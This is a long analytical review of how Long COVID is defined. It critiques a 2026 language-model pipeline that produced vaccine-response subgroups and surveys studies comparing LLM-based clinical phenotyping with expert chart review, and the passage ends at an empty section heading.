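Long COVID, formally called post-acute sequelae of SARS-CoV-2 infection (PASC), has no test, so Thaweethai and colleagues built their definition by comparing the symptoms of people who had and had not been infected. They took 8,646 infected and 1,118 uninfected adults, weighted the groups to match in age, sex and ethnicity, and asked about 44 symptoms at least six months after the infection or, for the uninfected, after a negative test. They then used LASSO, a regression method that discards variables that add little, to select the symptoms that best separated the two groups.

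Twelve symptoms remained, and each received points according to its weight in the regression. A change in smell or taste counts for 8 points and post-exertional malaise (symptoms that worsen after effort) for 7. Chronic cough counts for 4, brain fog and thirst for 3 each, and palpitations and chest pain for 2 each. Fatigue, dizziness, stomach or bowel trouble, abnormal movements, and changes in sexual desire or capacity count for 1 each. A person with 12 points or more is classified as "PASC positive".

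The points measure how well a symptom distinguishes infected people from uninfected people after accounting for the other symptoms, not how much suffering it causes. Someone with a lost sense of smell and a chronic cough scores 12 and qualifies, while someone with brain fog, chest pain, palpitations, fatigue, dizziness and bowel trouble scores 10 and does not. Thaweethai and colleagues were careful to call people below the threshold "unspecified" rather than healthy, and about a quarter of this group met the study's criteria for poor health or limited activity.

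The researchers chose the threshold of 12 by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a rule on part of the data and tests it on the rest. This guards against a threshold that suits only one sample, but it doesn't show that people who score 12 or more have a disease and people who score lower don't, because the data contained no independent diagnosis to test against. Among infected participants, 23% scored 12 or more, compared with 3.7% of uninfected participants. When the researchers dropped the requirement that some symptoms be severe, the share of infected participants who met the threshold rose to 27%. When they kept it and also required poor health or limited activity, the share who met the criteria fell to 17%. The loosest version therefore included 866 more people than the strictest, using the same answers from the same 8,646 infected participants.

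The correction formula can't fix the estimate either, because the sensitivity is unknown. In the group that joined soon after an Omicron infection, 10% were positive, compared with 4.6% of similar people with no known infection. If all of those 4.6% are false positives, specificity is 95.4%. The true rate would then be about 6% if sensitivity were 90%, and about 12% if it were 50%. The specificity figure is also wrong if some of the people with no known infection had in fact caught the virus.

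Geng, Erlandson and colleagues, in *2024 Update of the RECOVER-Adult Long COVID Research Index*, refitted the score to 13,647 participants, using a longer list of symptoms that patient groups had helped to draw up. The new index added shortness of breath and sleep apnoea, and dropped bowel trouble, sexual changes and abnormal movements. The threshold became 11. The share of infected people with "likely" Long COVID was 20%, compared with 21% under the old index, but a new category of "possible" Long COVID included another 39%. The estimated share with the condition is therefore 20% or 59%, depending on whether "possible" cases are counted.

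Other researchers have treated the PASC index cut-off as more settled than its developers did. *Development of a Definition* presents the index as a first step that needs refinement, but *Kinetics of the PASC Index in Long COVID* describes 12 points as meeting "the diagnostic criterion". *A Cohort Study Characterizing the Outcomes Following an Acute SARS-CoV-2 Infection* used a cut-off of 11 or 12, depending on which version of the index was in use that year. The language model in Wang and colleagues' pipeline also derived its patient subgroups from this index.

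### Choosing a definition

Studies define Long COVID differently. The World Health Organization requires symptoms that are present three months after infection, last at least two months and have no other explanation. By that standard, 41% of Lora Mantilla and colleagues' patients had Long COVID a year after leaving hospital. *Definition of the Post-COVID syndrome using a symptom-based Post-COVID score* used a German score and found at least moderate illness in 44.5% of a mostly hospitalised group and at least mild illness in 64.3%. *Persistent CD8+ T cell proliferation and activation in COVID-19 adult survivors* required only one major symptom that persisted 14 days after a positive test, when many people are just getting over the infection. Some of the variation in the percentages arises because some groups were sicker, so it can't all be attributed to the definitions. But a model that pools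 these studies under one label combines patients who meet different criteria.

The 2024 US National Academies committee set the broadest definition, requiring only a chronic condition that follows infection, lasts at least three months and affects one or more organ systems. Critics object that this will include people who are ill for other reasons. Troxel, Krishnan and Verduzco-Gutierrez (2025), in *The 2024 NASEM Long COVID Definition as a Starting Point for Research*, reply that the committee deliberately preferred false positives to missed cases, because researchers have attributed more than 200 symptoms to Long COVID and understand its causes poorly. Each study can add narrower criteria and explain them. They oppose replacing the definition with a score, because nobody had validated the thresholds in other populations.

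RECOVER's method, by design, gives few points to a patient whose exhaustion began after COVID-19 but is of a kind that many uninfected people also have. The National Academies' definition includes that patient. More data of the same sort will not settle which is right, because the dispute is partly about whether it is worse to miss people who have the condition or to include people who don't.

In decision theory, the cut-off for applying a label depends on the relative harm of missed cases and false labels. If a model correctly estimates each patient's probability of having Long COVID, and missing a case is four times as harmful as a false label, it makes sense to label everyone above 20%. If a false label is four times as harmful, the cut-off should be 80%. Data can supply the probability but not the relative harm, which depends on how the label is used. In a trial of a risky drug, a false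 label exposes someone to side effects without benefit and weakens the trial. For disability support, a missed case can leave a sick person without an income. Troxel and colleagues list benefits and insurance coverage among the purposes of the definition, and Castro and colleagues warn against using their own model to deny benefits, since it could miss people with a single symptom. Clinicians can judge some of these harms, but patients and the public bodies that pay for care should have a say in judging others.

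A threshold can also change a study's findings. Brannock and colleagues' model gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, and they counted scores above 0.9 as Long COVID. Under that rule, 1.7% of patients had it, and vaccinated people had 30% lower odds after adjustment. They published results for several thresholds, and the apparent benefit shrank as the threshold fell. The looser labels may have included people without the condition, which would dilute the effect, or vaccination may mainly prevent the severe cases that score highest, which is closer to the researchers' own suggestion. Shen and colleagues repeated their vaccine analysis under three alternative definitions. An agent that reported only the strongest result would hide how much it depended on the threshold.

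### When the patient's report is the right measure

Some researchers and patients would object to much of this because fatigue is an experience, and the person who has it is the best authority on it. Gottlieb and colleagues chose self-report, citing the range of possible symptoms and the role that patients should have in defining the condition. The objection is correct about the symptom itself. A normal C-reactive protein result does not show that an exhausted patient is mistaken, and a doctor's failure to record fatigue is not evidence that it was absent.

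Patient reports are also good outcomes in a randomised trial, where people who complain readily should be spread evenly between the groups. Participants in Yoon and colleagues' study had been randomly assigned to receive either plasma from recovered patients or a placebo. Eighteen months later, symptoms did not clearly differ between the groups (the odds ratio for fever or fatigue was 0.95, with an uncertainty range of 0.54 to 1.67). Asking the patients was the right way to measure symptoms, but the result is weaker because they knew by then which treatment they had received, and only 38% of those invited took part.

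Patients are the authority on what they feel, but not on what caused it. In RECOVER's first analysis, 38% of infected people reported substantial fatigue, but so did 17% of uninfected people. All of them may have described their fatigue accurately, but none could tell from the feeling alone whether the virus was responsible, and neither can a model that reads their answers. Accurate answers are also not necessarily comparable between groups. If men and women use the word "severe" differently, a comparison of their answers will reflect that difference as well as any difference in illness.

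Patients' self-reports carry the least authority on facts that take a record or an instrument to establish, such as the date of an infection or the number of vaccine doses. For example, the revised RECOVER index counts sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, as one of its eleven self-reported symptoms. Doctors diagnose it with an overnight recording, and a patient who sleeps alone and has never had that test may not know they have the condition.

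## Case study: a language-model pipeline for Long COVID subgroups

In March 2026, Wang, Shen and colleagues published the Grace Cycle, a hypothesis loop they tested on Long COVID. A language model read vaccination dates and symptom scores from RECOVER, and people revised the hypotheses. The result was three subgroups among 13,511 adults, named Protected, Responder and Refractory. *Immunological Density Shapes Recovery Trajectories in Long COVID* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint released two months earlier, had presented the same people and subgroups.

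A single study can show what an expert reviewer might find before anyone acts on the results, and at which step each problem entered, but not how often pipelines like this one go wrong. Anyone can recompute the published figures, but only the research team has the patient data, so several apparent errors are best put to them as questions.

### How the loop ran

Each participant's history was a dated list of vaccine doses and of scores on RECOVER's twelve-symptom index, with about seven scores per person. The loop began with a hypothesis, such as that vaccination is not a primary driver of Long COVID. The model read the histories of 4 to 20 patients at a time and reported patterns for or against the hypothesis. The features were then changed, and people revised the hypothesis before another round. The loop ended when the evidence and the hypothesis agreed. The number of COVID-19 vaccine doses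 so far and the number of days since the latest dose became central features of the analysis.

The model in the January preprint was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Wang and colleagues used it only to suggest hypotheses and calculated every effect with ordinary statistics. In the prompt, they sensibly warned the model about missing data and misspelt vaccine brands, and told it not to infer causes from timing alone.

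Two choices made before the first round did more to shape the result. The histories contained vaccinations and scores but no drugs, new infections or other illnesses, so the model could attribute a fall in a score only to a vaccine or the passage of time. The prompt also included instructions to compare scores before and after vaccination, and to compare different patients, for example "one improving vs one persistent". Two of the three final groups are people who improved and people whose symptoms persisted. These groups may well reflect a real pattern, but the prompt had already described it, which a clinician who reviewed only the model's summaries would not have known.

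### Stopping at agreement

The model's readings of different patients contradicted one another. It linked a higher number of doses to lasting low scores in one place, but elsewhere found support for the hypothesis that vaccination is not a primary driver. It described some patients whose scores rose and fell regardless of doses after enrolment, and one who had three doses before enrolment and still developed high scores. These readings could all be correct, because small batches of patients differ. The problem is a rule that lets the loop continue past the disagreements and stop at the first match.

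Suppose vaccination has no effect and symptoms fluctuate at random, so that half of all patients have lower symptom scores at the visit after a dose. In a batch of ten patients, seven or more will have improved 17% of the time, which looks like a vaccine effect. A loop that reads a new batch whenever the evidence contradicts its hypothesis has an 85% chance of finding at least one such batch in its first ten. Reading all 13,511 histories at 20 per batch would take 676 batches.

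Revising the hypothesis makes agreement even easier. If "vaccination lowers scores" fails in one batch, a person can change it to "vaccination lowers scores in some patients", which nearly any batch will support. The final scheme has this form. It classifies patients as Responders if their scores fall and Refractory if their scores stay high, so neither outcome can count against the idea that some people are sensitive to doses. The human in this loop, whose job is to revise the hypothesis until it fits, may therefore make the problem worse.

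A stricter version would fix the number of rounds in advance, keep a record of every hypothesis that failed, and test the final hypothesis on patients whose records neither the model nor the team had seen. It would also have to allow the loop to end without a finding.

### Three groups and their tests

The team assigned people to groups by whether their scores reached 12, the cut-off in RECOVER's first index.

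| Group | Rule | People | Mean highest score | Mean score by number of doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Always below 12 | 9,544 | 4.98 | 1.79 at two doses, 1.37 at five |
| Responder | At least one fall from 12 or more to below 12 | 3,302 | 18.40 | 10.38 at one dose, about 8.2 at five |
| Refractory | Always 12 or more | 665 | 22.80 | 20.54 at one dose, 24.43 at ten |

The March abstract calls all 13,511 people "Long Covid participants", but under these rules only 3,967 of them (29%) ever reached the cut-off. Wang and colleagues confirm that the sample also includes some of RECOVER's uninfected volunteers, so some of the Protected may never have caught the virus.

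To show that the groups differ, the team ranked all participants by their highest score and compared the groups' average ranks with a Kruskal–Wallis test. Because the same score had defined the groups, the test was bound to find a difference. The team nevertheless took the highly significant result (H = 4,215, P < 0.001) as confirmation of "distinct clinical trajectories".

The group definitions determine most of the test result. Protected people never reach a score of 12 and everyone else does, so the Protected must fill ranks 1 to 9,544, with an average of 4,772.5. The other 3,967 people fill the ranks above, with an average of 11,528. These averages give an H of at least 8,400, whatever the patients' actual scores. The published H is 4,215, about half that, but the published effect size of 0.63 fits the higher value. Dividing H by the number of participants minus one gives 0.62 for 8,400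 and 0.31 for 4,215. The team should clarify which published figure is correct. If the effect size is correct, nearly all of it comes from the rule that created the groups.

To check stability, the team drew 100 random resamples of the participants, formed the groups again, and measured the overlap with the original groups on a scale where 1 means identical membership. The scores were 0.970 for Protected, 0.994 for Responder and 0.972 for Refractory, all above the team's 0.85 threshold for strong stability. Under a fixed rule, however, a person's group depends only on that person's own scores, so resampling the other participants cannot change it and the overlap should be exactly 1. Something in the procedure must have varied between resamples, and readers need to know what it was. Whatever it was, the groups' repeatability is not evidence that there are three kinds of patient.

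The team also fitted a standard latent class trajectory model, which estimates typical courses from all participants' scores, with three classes. One class, with 37.9% of participants, had persistently high scores, and the other two started low and declined at different speeds. The team considers these shapes broadly similar to those of its own groups, but the sizes differ. The persistently high class has about 5,100 people, which is more than the number who ever reached a score of 12, while the Refractory group has 5% of participants. Neither of the other two classes resembles people who were clearly ill and got better.

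The standard model did not reach a stable solution, and the variation within one class shrank almost to zero. The team concluded that such models suit this kind of data badly and that its own framework avoids the failure. This gives the framework too much credit, because a fixed cut-off involves no estimation and so cannot fail in this way. The variation might also shrink almost to zero if thousands of people score zero at every visit, and statisticians have models for data with many zeros. Other groups have fitted trajectory models to Long COVID symptoms. *Two-year trajectories of COVID-19 symptoms and their association with illness perception* reports four symptom courses among 292 people in Amsterdam. *Longitudinal Patient-Reported Outcome Trajectories in Long COVID*, which used a trajectory model in a drug trial, cautions that interpreting the clusters is subjective and that other populations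 may not produce the same ones.

### People who got worse, and people who went up and down

Someone who scores 3 at the first two visits and 15 at all later ones fits none of the three rules, because their score is not always below 12, is not always above it, and never falls from high to low. Yet the groups add up to 13,511, the whole sample. Either nobody followed this course or the team assigned such people to a group without describing how.

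The first possibility is hard to believe. RECOVER's *R3 Seminar Recap* (2026) summarises the programme's own study of 3,659 infected adults over 15 months, which found eight symptom courses. In two of them, which together included 14% of participants, symptoms worsened. Not all of these people will have crossed the cut-off, but some very probably did.

If the Protected group included them, that would also explain why Wang and colleagues report rapid early recovery in that group, whose members by definition had nothing to recover from. The January preprint plots time to recovery, defined as a first score below 12 after a high one. The curves for the other two groups add no evidence, because patients were classed as Responders or Refractory by whether they recovered.

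The Responder rule, by contrast, includes too many people. A person qualifies with one visit below 12, even if they are ill again three months later. In RECOVER's study, 10.3% of participants met the criteria for Long COVID at three months. Of these, 46% had scores that stayed high, 35% moved above and below the cut-off, and 18% improved. The Grace rule would call the last two groups Responders, so about two-thirds of the Responders in that sample would be people whose symptoms come and go. Gottlieb and colleagues likewise found that 47% of people with current Long COVID said their symptoms waxed and waned, compared with 26% who said they had improved.

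The number of visits also affects how patients are classified. A patient whose illness never changes might still score below 12 at one visit in ten. If the first score is high, that patient has a 47% chance of at least one low score over the next six visits and a 72% chance over the next twelve. Longer follow-up therefore makes a patient more likely to be labelled a Responder rather than Refractory, and it also allows time for more doses. If anyone had asked a doctor who treats Long COVID whether a single good visit counts as recovery, the doctor would probably have mentioned fluctuation at once.

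### Doses and time

Across all 97,564 scores, the correlation between the number of doses and the symptom score was −0.043. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, which here is 0.19%. The team's P value, about 6 in 10⁴², is the value one gets by treating the scores as if they came from 97,564 different people. Counting each of the 13,511 participants once would still give a P value below one in a million. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the link, and the main doubts are about its size and cause.

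The correlation also changes sign between groups, from −0.036 among Responders to +0.039 among the Refractory. Wang and colleagues interpret the negative correlation as reduced symptoms in dose-sensitive people and the positive one as persistent illness. It is more reasonable to treat neither as evidence of benefit or harm, because the two are almost the same size, and anyone who takes the first as evidence of benefit should also take the second as evidence of harm.

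Within the Responder group, scores are almost certain to fall as doses rise, because people are in the group for their falling scores and a dose count can only go up. For example, a Responder might score 14, 13, 9 and 7 at four visits, having had two, two, three and three doses by then. Anything else that only increases, such as the patient's age, would show the same pattern. Selecting people for a high score also leads to regression to the mean, because a more ordinary visit tends to follow an unusually bad one. *Long COVID Longitudinal Symptoms Burden Clusters Within A National Community-Based Cohort* reports that fatigue declined in all its clusters and warns that regression to the mean could explain some of the decline, because the clusters were formed from high early symptoms.

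The team's strongest statement is that recovery "is not a spontaneous event". It rests on a second correlation, of +0.052, between symptoms and time. The time variable counts days since the most recent vaccination, though most readers will assume it counts days since infection. As Wang and colleagues write the formula in January, any vaccination resets the variable to zero, possibly including a flu shot, since the histories also contained vaccines against other diseases. A person could recover steadily over three years without the variable ever passing twelve months. The correlation therefore cannot show whether Long COVID goes away by itself. It could even arise because people who feel ill put off their next dose. A reader without medical knowledge could find this problem by checking what the "time" feature contains.

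The percentages also need careful interpretation. The headline figure, a 20.7% improvement among Responders by the fifth dose, is a drop of about two points, from 10.4 to 8.2. The index gives two points for chest pain alone, and both averages are below the cut-off of 12. The team measured the drop from the average at dose 1, which was the highest, so any other average would look like an improvement. By the same method, the Protected improved by 23.2%, slightly more than the Responders, although they were never ill by the team's definition and their average changed by only 0.4 points.

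### Figures that do not fit together

Four other published figures conflict with each other or with the definitions.

The median age in the Protected group is 44, so at least half the group must be 44 or younger. Yet the March table puts only 32% in the 18–45 band and 52% in the 46–64 band. The January table gives counts instead, 3,084 and 5,014, and swapping them makes the figures consistent with the median. Someone probably swapped the two rows in January, and the error remained after the counts were converted to percentages. As printed, the table makes the Protected group look older than the other two, although its median age is the lowest.

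The mean highest score and the mean first score in the Protected group are identical. A person's highest score can't be lower than their first, so the means can match only if none of the 9,544 people ever scored higher than at their first visit, which is less likely than a copying error.

The mean highest score in this group appears as 4.98 ± 6.3. If the second number is a standard deviation, it is too large for scores between 0 and 12. With a mean of 4.98, the standard deviation of such scores can be at most 5.9, which happens when everyone scores either 0 or 12. The number may be some other measure of spread, or the group may contain people who scored above 12, which would fit with the missing patients who got worse.

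Wang and colleagues report a mean of 3.41 vaccine doses at enrolment for the Protected and 2.38 for Responders, but their counts of people by number of doses when the first score was taken don't match these means. Of the 9,544 Protected, 3,988 had three doses, 2,799 had four and almost none had more, so the mean would be about 3.0 even if all the rest had two. Among Responders, 1,567 had three doses and 854 had four, so the mean is at least 2.46 even if everyone else had none. The gap between the groups is therefore at most about half a dose by these counts, but about one dose by the published means. The figures may refer to slightly different dates, but the difference matters because heavier vaccination is part of the case for calling the first group Protected.

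A short program could run all four checks, so using a clinician for them would be a waste. The program would not decide which discrepancies affect the conclusions. The swapped age rows probably do not, but the question of who is in the Protected group does, since every comparison between the groups depends on the answer.

### What the names imply

In a drug trial, a responder is a patient who improves on the treatment, and a refractory disease is one that has not improved with treatment. The Grace Cycle's rules do not refer to treatment, so an unvaccinated person whose score goes from 14 to 10 is a Responder, as is someone whose last dose was two years before they got better. "Protected" suggests that something kept these people well, but the group includes people who were never infected.

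The subgroups could have had plainer names, such as "always below 12", "below 12 at least once after a high score" and "always 12 or above". RECOVER's researchers labelled their eight courses with letters and descriptions that don't suggest a cause, like "persistent, high symptom burden". Names matter because people repeat them without the limitations section. A doctor who reads that a patient belongs to a refractory subtype could conclude that another dose would be pointless, and an agent that draws on published papers could treat "vaccine responder" as an established kind of patient.

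Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about causation in both versions of the paper. In January, they called repeated vaccination "a catalyst for state transition" and saw potential for immunisation strategies "to drive clinical remission", but conceded that an observational study could not establish causality. In March, they dropped this language from the abstract and wrote more careful limitations, which say that the associations should not be interpreted as causal and name access to healthcare, other illnesses and behaviour as possible confounders. But the results section still describes recovery as "closely tied to cumulative vaccine exposure".

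To its credit, the team also acknowledges in those limitations that the scores rely on patients' recall and that human expertise remains essential for revising hypotheses and for clinical interpretation. It hopes to reduce the need for people in revising hypotheses, but based on this study, that would be premature. The people involved did not prevent the study's problems either. Their task was to improve the hypothesis, whereas the more serious faults lie in the definition of the groups, the time variable and the choice of what information the model received.

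### Vaccination after infection in other studies

The vaccine claim could still be true even if this analysis does not support it, but preventing Long COVID and treating it are separate questions. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of vaccination* deals with prevention, and the studies it covers generally found fewer cases and fewer symptoms among people with more doses. The Grace Cycle's dose count combines doses from before and after infection, so a low score in a person with four doses may mean that the illness never began.

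The largest study of treatment comes from Britain. In *Trajectory of long covid symptoms after covid-19 vaccination*, Ayoubkhani, Bermingham and colleagues (2022) followed 28,356 adults who were vaccinated after testing positive for COVID-19. Participants reported at monthly visits whether they currently had Long COVID. The analysis compared the level and trend of these reports before and after each dose, adjusting for time since infection. The odds of Long COVID fell by 12.8% after the first dose (uncertainty range 6.6% to 18.6%) and by another 8.8% after the second. If 20% of people had symptoms before the first dose, a 12.8% fall in the odds would reduce that to about 18%. Participants knew they had been vaccinated, which may have affected their answers, and half of those with a second dose were followed for 67 days or less after it.

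Smaller studies are less encouraging. *Impact of COVID-19 vaccination on symptoms and immune phenotypes in vaccine-naïve individuals* (Grady, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), which Wang and colleagues cite as an example of earlier work, reports on 16 people, with no comparison group. Twelve weeks after a first dose, 10 felt better, 3 felt the same and 3 felt worse. *Post-COVID-19 Vaccination and Long COVID* (Quach, Miglis and colleagues, 2024) reports responses from 128 patients of a Stanford clinic and 484 people in an international survey. About 60% of each group reported no change, and the rest were split fairly evenly between better and worse. *Therapeutic trials for long COVID-19*, by a taskforce of RECOVER researchers, describes a review of 12 studies. Most found improvement after one dose, but some found no benefit or a worsening.

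None of these studies assigned vaccination at random, and the survey that Quach and colleagues analysed shows why this matters for any count of doses. Among people who had no booster, 50% said vaccination had made their symptoms worse and 8% said it had improved them. Among those who had two kinds of booster, 11% reported worsening and 26% improvement. Boosters may have helped, but people who felt terrible after their first doses also had a good reason to refuse the next one. If many did refuse, more doses would go with better health even if no dose affected the illness. This could produce a correlation several times as strong as −0.043.

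Other research also contradicts the claim that Long COVID does not clear up by itself. *Factors associated with persistence or recovery from long COVID* followed 1,234 people who had the condition three months after infection. By six months, 41% had fully recovered, and the number of vaccinations was not significantly associated with recovery. *Revised estimates of types and duration of long COVID symptoms*, which uses insurance claims from 245 million American patients, estimates that the average health of people who had COVID-19 returned to its starting level within a year. But insurance claims contain only what doctors billed for, and average health can return to its starting level even if a minority stay ill for years, as the 665 Refractory participants apparently did.

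RECOVER's data could support a better test of the vaccine claim through target trial emulation, which Wang and colleagues list among their plans. Researchers would take everyone who scores 12 or more at a given visit and is due for a dose, and compare those who get it within the next three months with those who do not. The analysis would include all of them, even those who got worse. They would also need to know how each person felt after earlier doses, because that affects who comes back for another. The Grace Cycle's histories include each dose's date and brand but not the patient's reaction.

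## Validation studies: automated phenotyping against expert review

Nobody could check whether the Grace Cycle's subgroups were correct, because no expert had independently sorted the same patients. Narrower tasks allow such a comparison. Researchers have had models write phenotype rules, label patients, build features, grade severity and repeat published analyses, and have compared the output with a human reference. Some references are the judgements of people who read the charts, while others are an older rule, a severity score or a published paper, and agreement with those is weaker evidence that the output is correct.

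### Writing phenotype rules

Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations*, tested whether models can turn a written definition into a database query. They gave the documents for five phenotypes from a public library to two 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Each model received each document in three versions (complete, text only and diagrams only), which produced 30 queries. Two phenotyping experts scored every query from 0 to 4 on seven qualities, including logic, timing and choice of codes. Their scores agreed well (weighted kappa of 0.80 for o3's queries and 0.90 for Claude's). Queries written from the text alone scored almost as well as those from the complete document, but those from diagrams alone scored far worse.

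The experts found seven kinds of error. Some queries had faulty logic. For example, o3 accepted a single diagnosis or laboratory result as proof of autoimmune disease, where the document required repeated diagnoses over time. Some code lists were incomplete. Claude, for example, left cholesterol drugs out of a rule for inherited high cholesterol. Some queries used the database wrongly, for instance by searching for words instead of codes, and others had wrong thresholds. Claude also made up some criteria, including autoimmune conditions. Other queries oversimplified the criteria, so that any one item on a list was enough to classify a patient as having diabetes. Both models misread diagrams and missed exclusions, such as the one for very high triglycerides.

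Some of these errors are more serious than others. Yan and colleagues count it as clinically significant that Claude wrote "at least three times" the normal creatinine level where the document had "more than three times". This changes the label only for patients at exactly three times the normal level. Accepting a single test result as autoimmune disease is more serious because it changes who is counted as having the disease. Average scores can hide such a mistake. The autoimmune queries got the highest ratings of the five phenotypes but contained several of the worst individual errors.

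Checking whether a query runs is an even weaker test. Yan and colleagues report that all 30 queries ran after minor fixes, yet the experts' notes describe one that had placeholder table names and no real codes and would need substantial work. The experts judged the queries against the documents and never looked at patients' charts, so a query with the highest score could still select the wrong patients. Yan and colleagues conclude that expert review of every query should be mandatory.

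Ye and colleagues ran their eight systems' diabetes queries on patient data and compared the results with an established rule from eMERGE, an American research network that links health records to genetic data. Without a detailed description of the database, none of the queries ran unchanged on the University of North Carolina's hospital records. With that description, sensitivity rose above 90%, but PPV stayed much lower. The systems' F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and PPV and equal 1 when both are perfect, ranged from 0.57 to 0.68, compared with 0.54 for a search of diagnosis codes alone. At a sensitivity of 90% or more, the systems' scores imply that only about 40% to 55% of flagged patients met the reference definition. Some of the others may still have diabetes, because the reference is itself a rule with strict criteria, but confirming this would require chart review.

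Aldeia, Herman and La Cava (2025), in *Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension*, used as their reference a physician's review of the charts of about 1,200 primary-care patients at the University of Pennsylvania. They asked GPT-4o for a short program that estimates the probability of treatment-resistant hypertension, which is high blood pressure that persists on three drugs or needs four. They then ran the program on patients with known diagnoses, showed the model up to ten false positives and ten false negatives, and had it revise the program. They did this for at most ten rounds.

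They then tested the results on 300 held-out patients, measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages PPV over all levels of sensitivity. Guessing would score 0.24, the share of the 300 who had the condition. When the prompt only named the condition, revision raised the score from 0.61 to 0.86. When the prompt gave a full definition and a list of features picked by experts, revision raised it from 0.71 to 0.79. An earlier machine-learning rule scored 0.80, and a far larger, uninterpretable model scored 0.90. Automatically tuning the numbers in the two revised programs lowered the first program's score from 0.86 to 0.74 and raised the second's from 0.79 to 0.85. With only about 72 affected patients in the test, gaps of this size are hard to interpret.

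The physician contributed more than Aldeia and colleagues suggest when they stress how few expert labels the loop needs. They base this on the model having received at most 200 misclassified patients. But in each round the model also received its program's accuracy on the whole training set, and the researchers chose the final program by its accuracy on reviewed patients, so hundreds more charts influenced the result.

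The strongest argument for this approach is that a clinician can read the program. The final version more than halves a patient's probability if the record contains both a potassium prescription and a diagnosis of low potassium. But in the full group, hypertension with low potassium was four times as common among patients with resistant hypertension as among the others (41% against 10%). Aldeia and colleagues suspect that the penalty reflects how patients came to be in the training data. A doctor would want it removed or explained, because the purpose of the rule is to find people to screen for primary aldosteronism, a treatable hormonal disorder that can cause both resistant hypertension and low potassium. Without feedback, the models also sometimes wrote programs that gave features random weights, an error that produces no error message, like OpenScientist's reading of empty cells as zeros.

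### Labelling patients

A model can also label patients directly, without a rule. Pungitore and colleagues had small open-weight models read the records of 159,701 intensive-care stays and identify which types of breathing support each patient had received, and in what order. They used an earlier rule-based algorithm as the reference. The table gives results for the best model, Mistral Small, and the last column is calculated from the others.

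| Breathing support | Stays by the reference rule | Stays the model labelled | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator only | 16,736 | 33,537 | 90% | 86% | 45% |
| Mask only | 6,833 | 7,060 | 64% | 98% | 62% |
| Mask, then ventilator | 1,466 | 2,063 | 44% | 99% | 31% |
| High-flow oxygen, then ventilator | 568 | 377 | 3% | 99.8% | 4% |

Pungitore and colleagues emphasise the near-perfect specificity, but this is easy to achieve for a rare label, since a model that never used the label would score 100%. Mistral found about 16 of the 568 patients who went from high-flow oxygen to a ventilator. These are the patients in whom the gentler treatment failed, and a study of when to start ventilation would depend on them. The researchers think that working out both the treatments and their order in one step was too hard for models of this size, and larger current models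 may well do better.

The reference is also flawed. Any record of certain drugs counted as a sign of ventilation, but clinicians on the project pointed out that patients on gentler support may receive some of these drugs too, though not as a continuous infusion. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore be correct, and counting them would require the charts. People still had to write the definitions for the prompts and check the output.

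Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline*, compared a model with clinicians who had read the patients' notes. Rett syndrome is a severe genetic disorder of brain development, and trofinetide is the first drug approved for it. The pipeline searched 26,763 notes on 108 patients at Texas Children's Hospital for 18 side effects and symptoms. It used Claude Opus 4.6 in two roles, with one prompt casting it as an expert in clinical text and the other as a medical specialist, and recorded a finding only when both roles agreed. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated readers, because a single model can make the same mistake in both roles.

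The full comparison covered one side effect, diarrhoea. Clinicians labelled 183 six-month periods from 56 patients and found diarrhoea in 47. The pipeline agreed with them on 84% of the periods, compared with 37% for a keyword search. But labelling every period as free of diarrhoea would have given 74% agreement. The pipeline found 30 of the 47 periods with diarrhoea and wrongly flagged 12 others.

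Palacios and colleagues attribute none of the 29 disagreements to a clear misreading. In 14, the clinicians and the model applied different thresholds for severity. In 12, the evidence was in a neighbouring six-month period, and in 3 there was no evidence in the notes that the model read. However, the researchers sorted the disagreements with an automatic rule based on which period the notes fell in. They acknowledge that this rule cannot detect whether the model misunderstood a note, so the lack of recorded misreadings is weak evidence that the model made none.

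For each of the other 17 findings, clinicians checked only six of the pipeline's answers, three positive and three negative. They agreed with 92 of the 102 answers, and most of the ten errors came from treating a past problem as a current one. The pipeline got all six answers right for nine findings, but with so few checks, its true accuracy on any one of them could be as low as 54%. The clinicians also judged the pipeline's existing answers, which is an easier standard than labelling the notes independently and comparing the results. Two nurses and two neurologists did all of this work, and they had also chosen which findings the pipeline would look for.

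In *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication*, Schuemie, Ostropolets and colleagues (2025) used language models instead of human chart reviewers to check a phenotyping rule's labels. The models read summaries from KEEPER rather than whole charts. KEEPER is software that extracts the symptoms, tests, treatments and other diagnoses relevant to one disease. An earlier study, *Scalable and interpretable alternative to chart review for phenotype evaluation*, had found that reviewers who used KEEPER did no worse than reviewers with full charts and took much less time.

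GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Schuemie and colleagues asked it only whether each patient had the disease, its sensitivity was 98.5% and its specificity 3%, because it accepted almost any diagnosis code as proof. After noticing this in its answers, they added a reminder that one diagnosis is not enough. This change alone raised specificity from 19% to 83%, while sensitivity fell from 97.5% to 82%. They then froze the prompt and tested it on 310 other patients across ten diseases, each of whom four or five people had also reviewed. GPT-4 balanced sensitivity and specificity about as well as the human reviewers did. Building and testing the system took 1,828 manual reviews.

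Cheap review lets teams look for cases that a rule missed. Teams usually review only the patients a rule has flagged, so they can estimate its PPV but not its sensitivity. GPT-4 reviewed 25,000 records of people who might have rheumatoid arthritis for about $900, while Schuemie and colleagues estimated that manual review would cost $2.5 million. It judged 360 to be true cases. Against those judgements, an existing rule had a PPV of 56.5% and a sensitivity of 93%.

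Both figures assume that GPT-4 was always right. A sensitivity of 93% means that the rule missed about 25 of the 360 cases, among more than 24,000 patients it had not flagged. If GPT-4 wrongly called one in a thousand of those patients a case, its mistakes would account for all 25. The published uncertainty range of 90% to 95.5% doesn't account for such errors. The rule comes from OHDSI, an international network for research on health records, which has not left reviewing cases entirely to models. *Phenotype Aphril Week 2* (Ryan, 2026) outlines an interactive session for its members on adjudicating cases with KEEPER.

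### Features and severity grades

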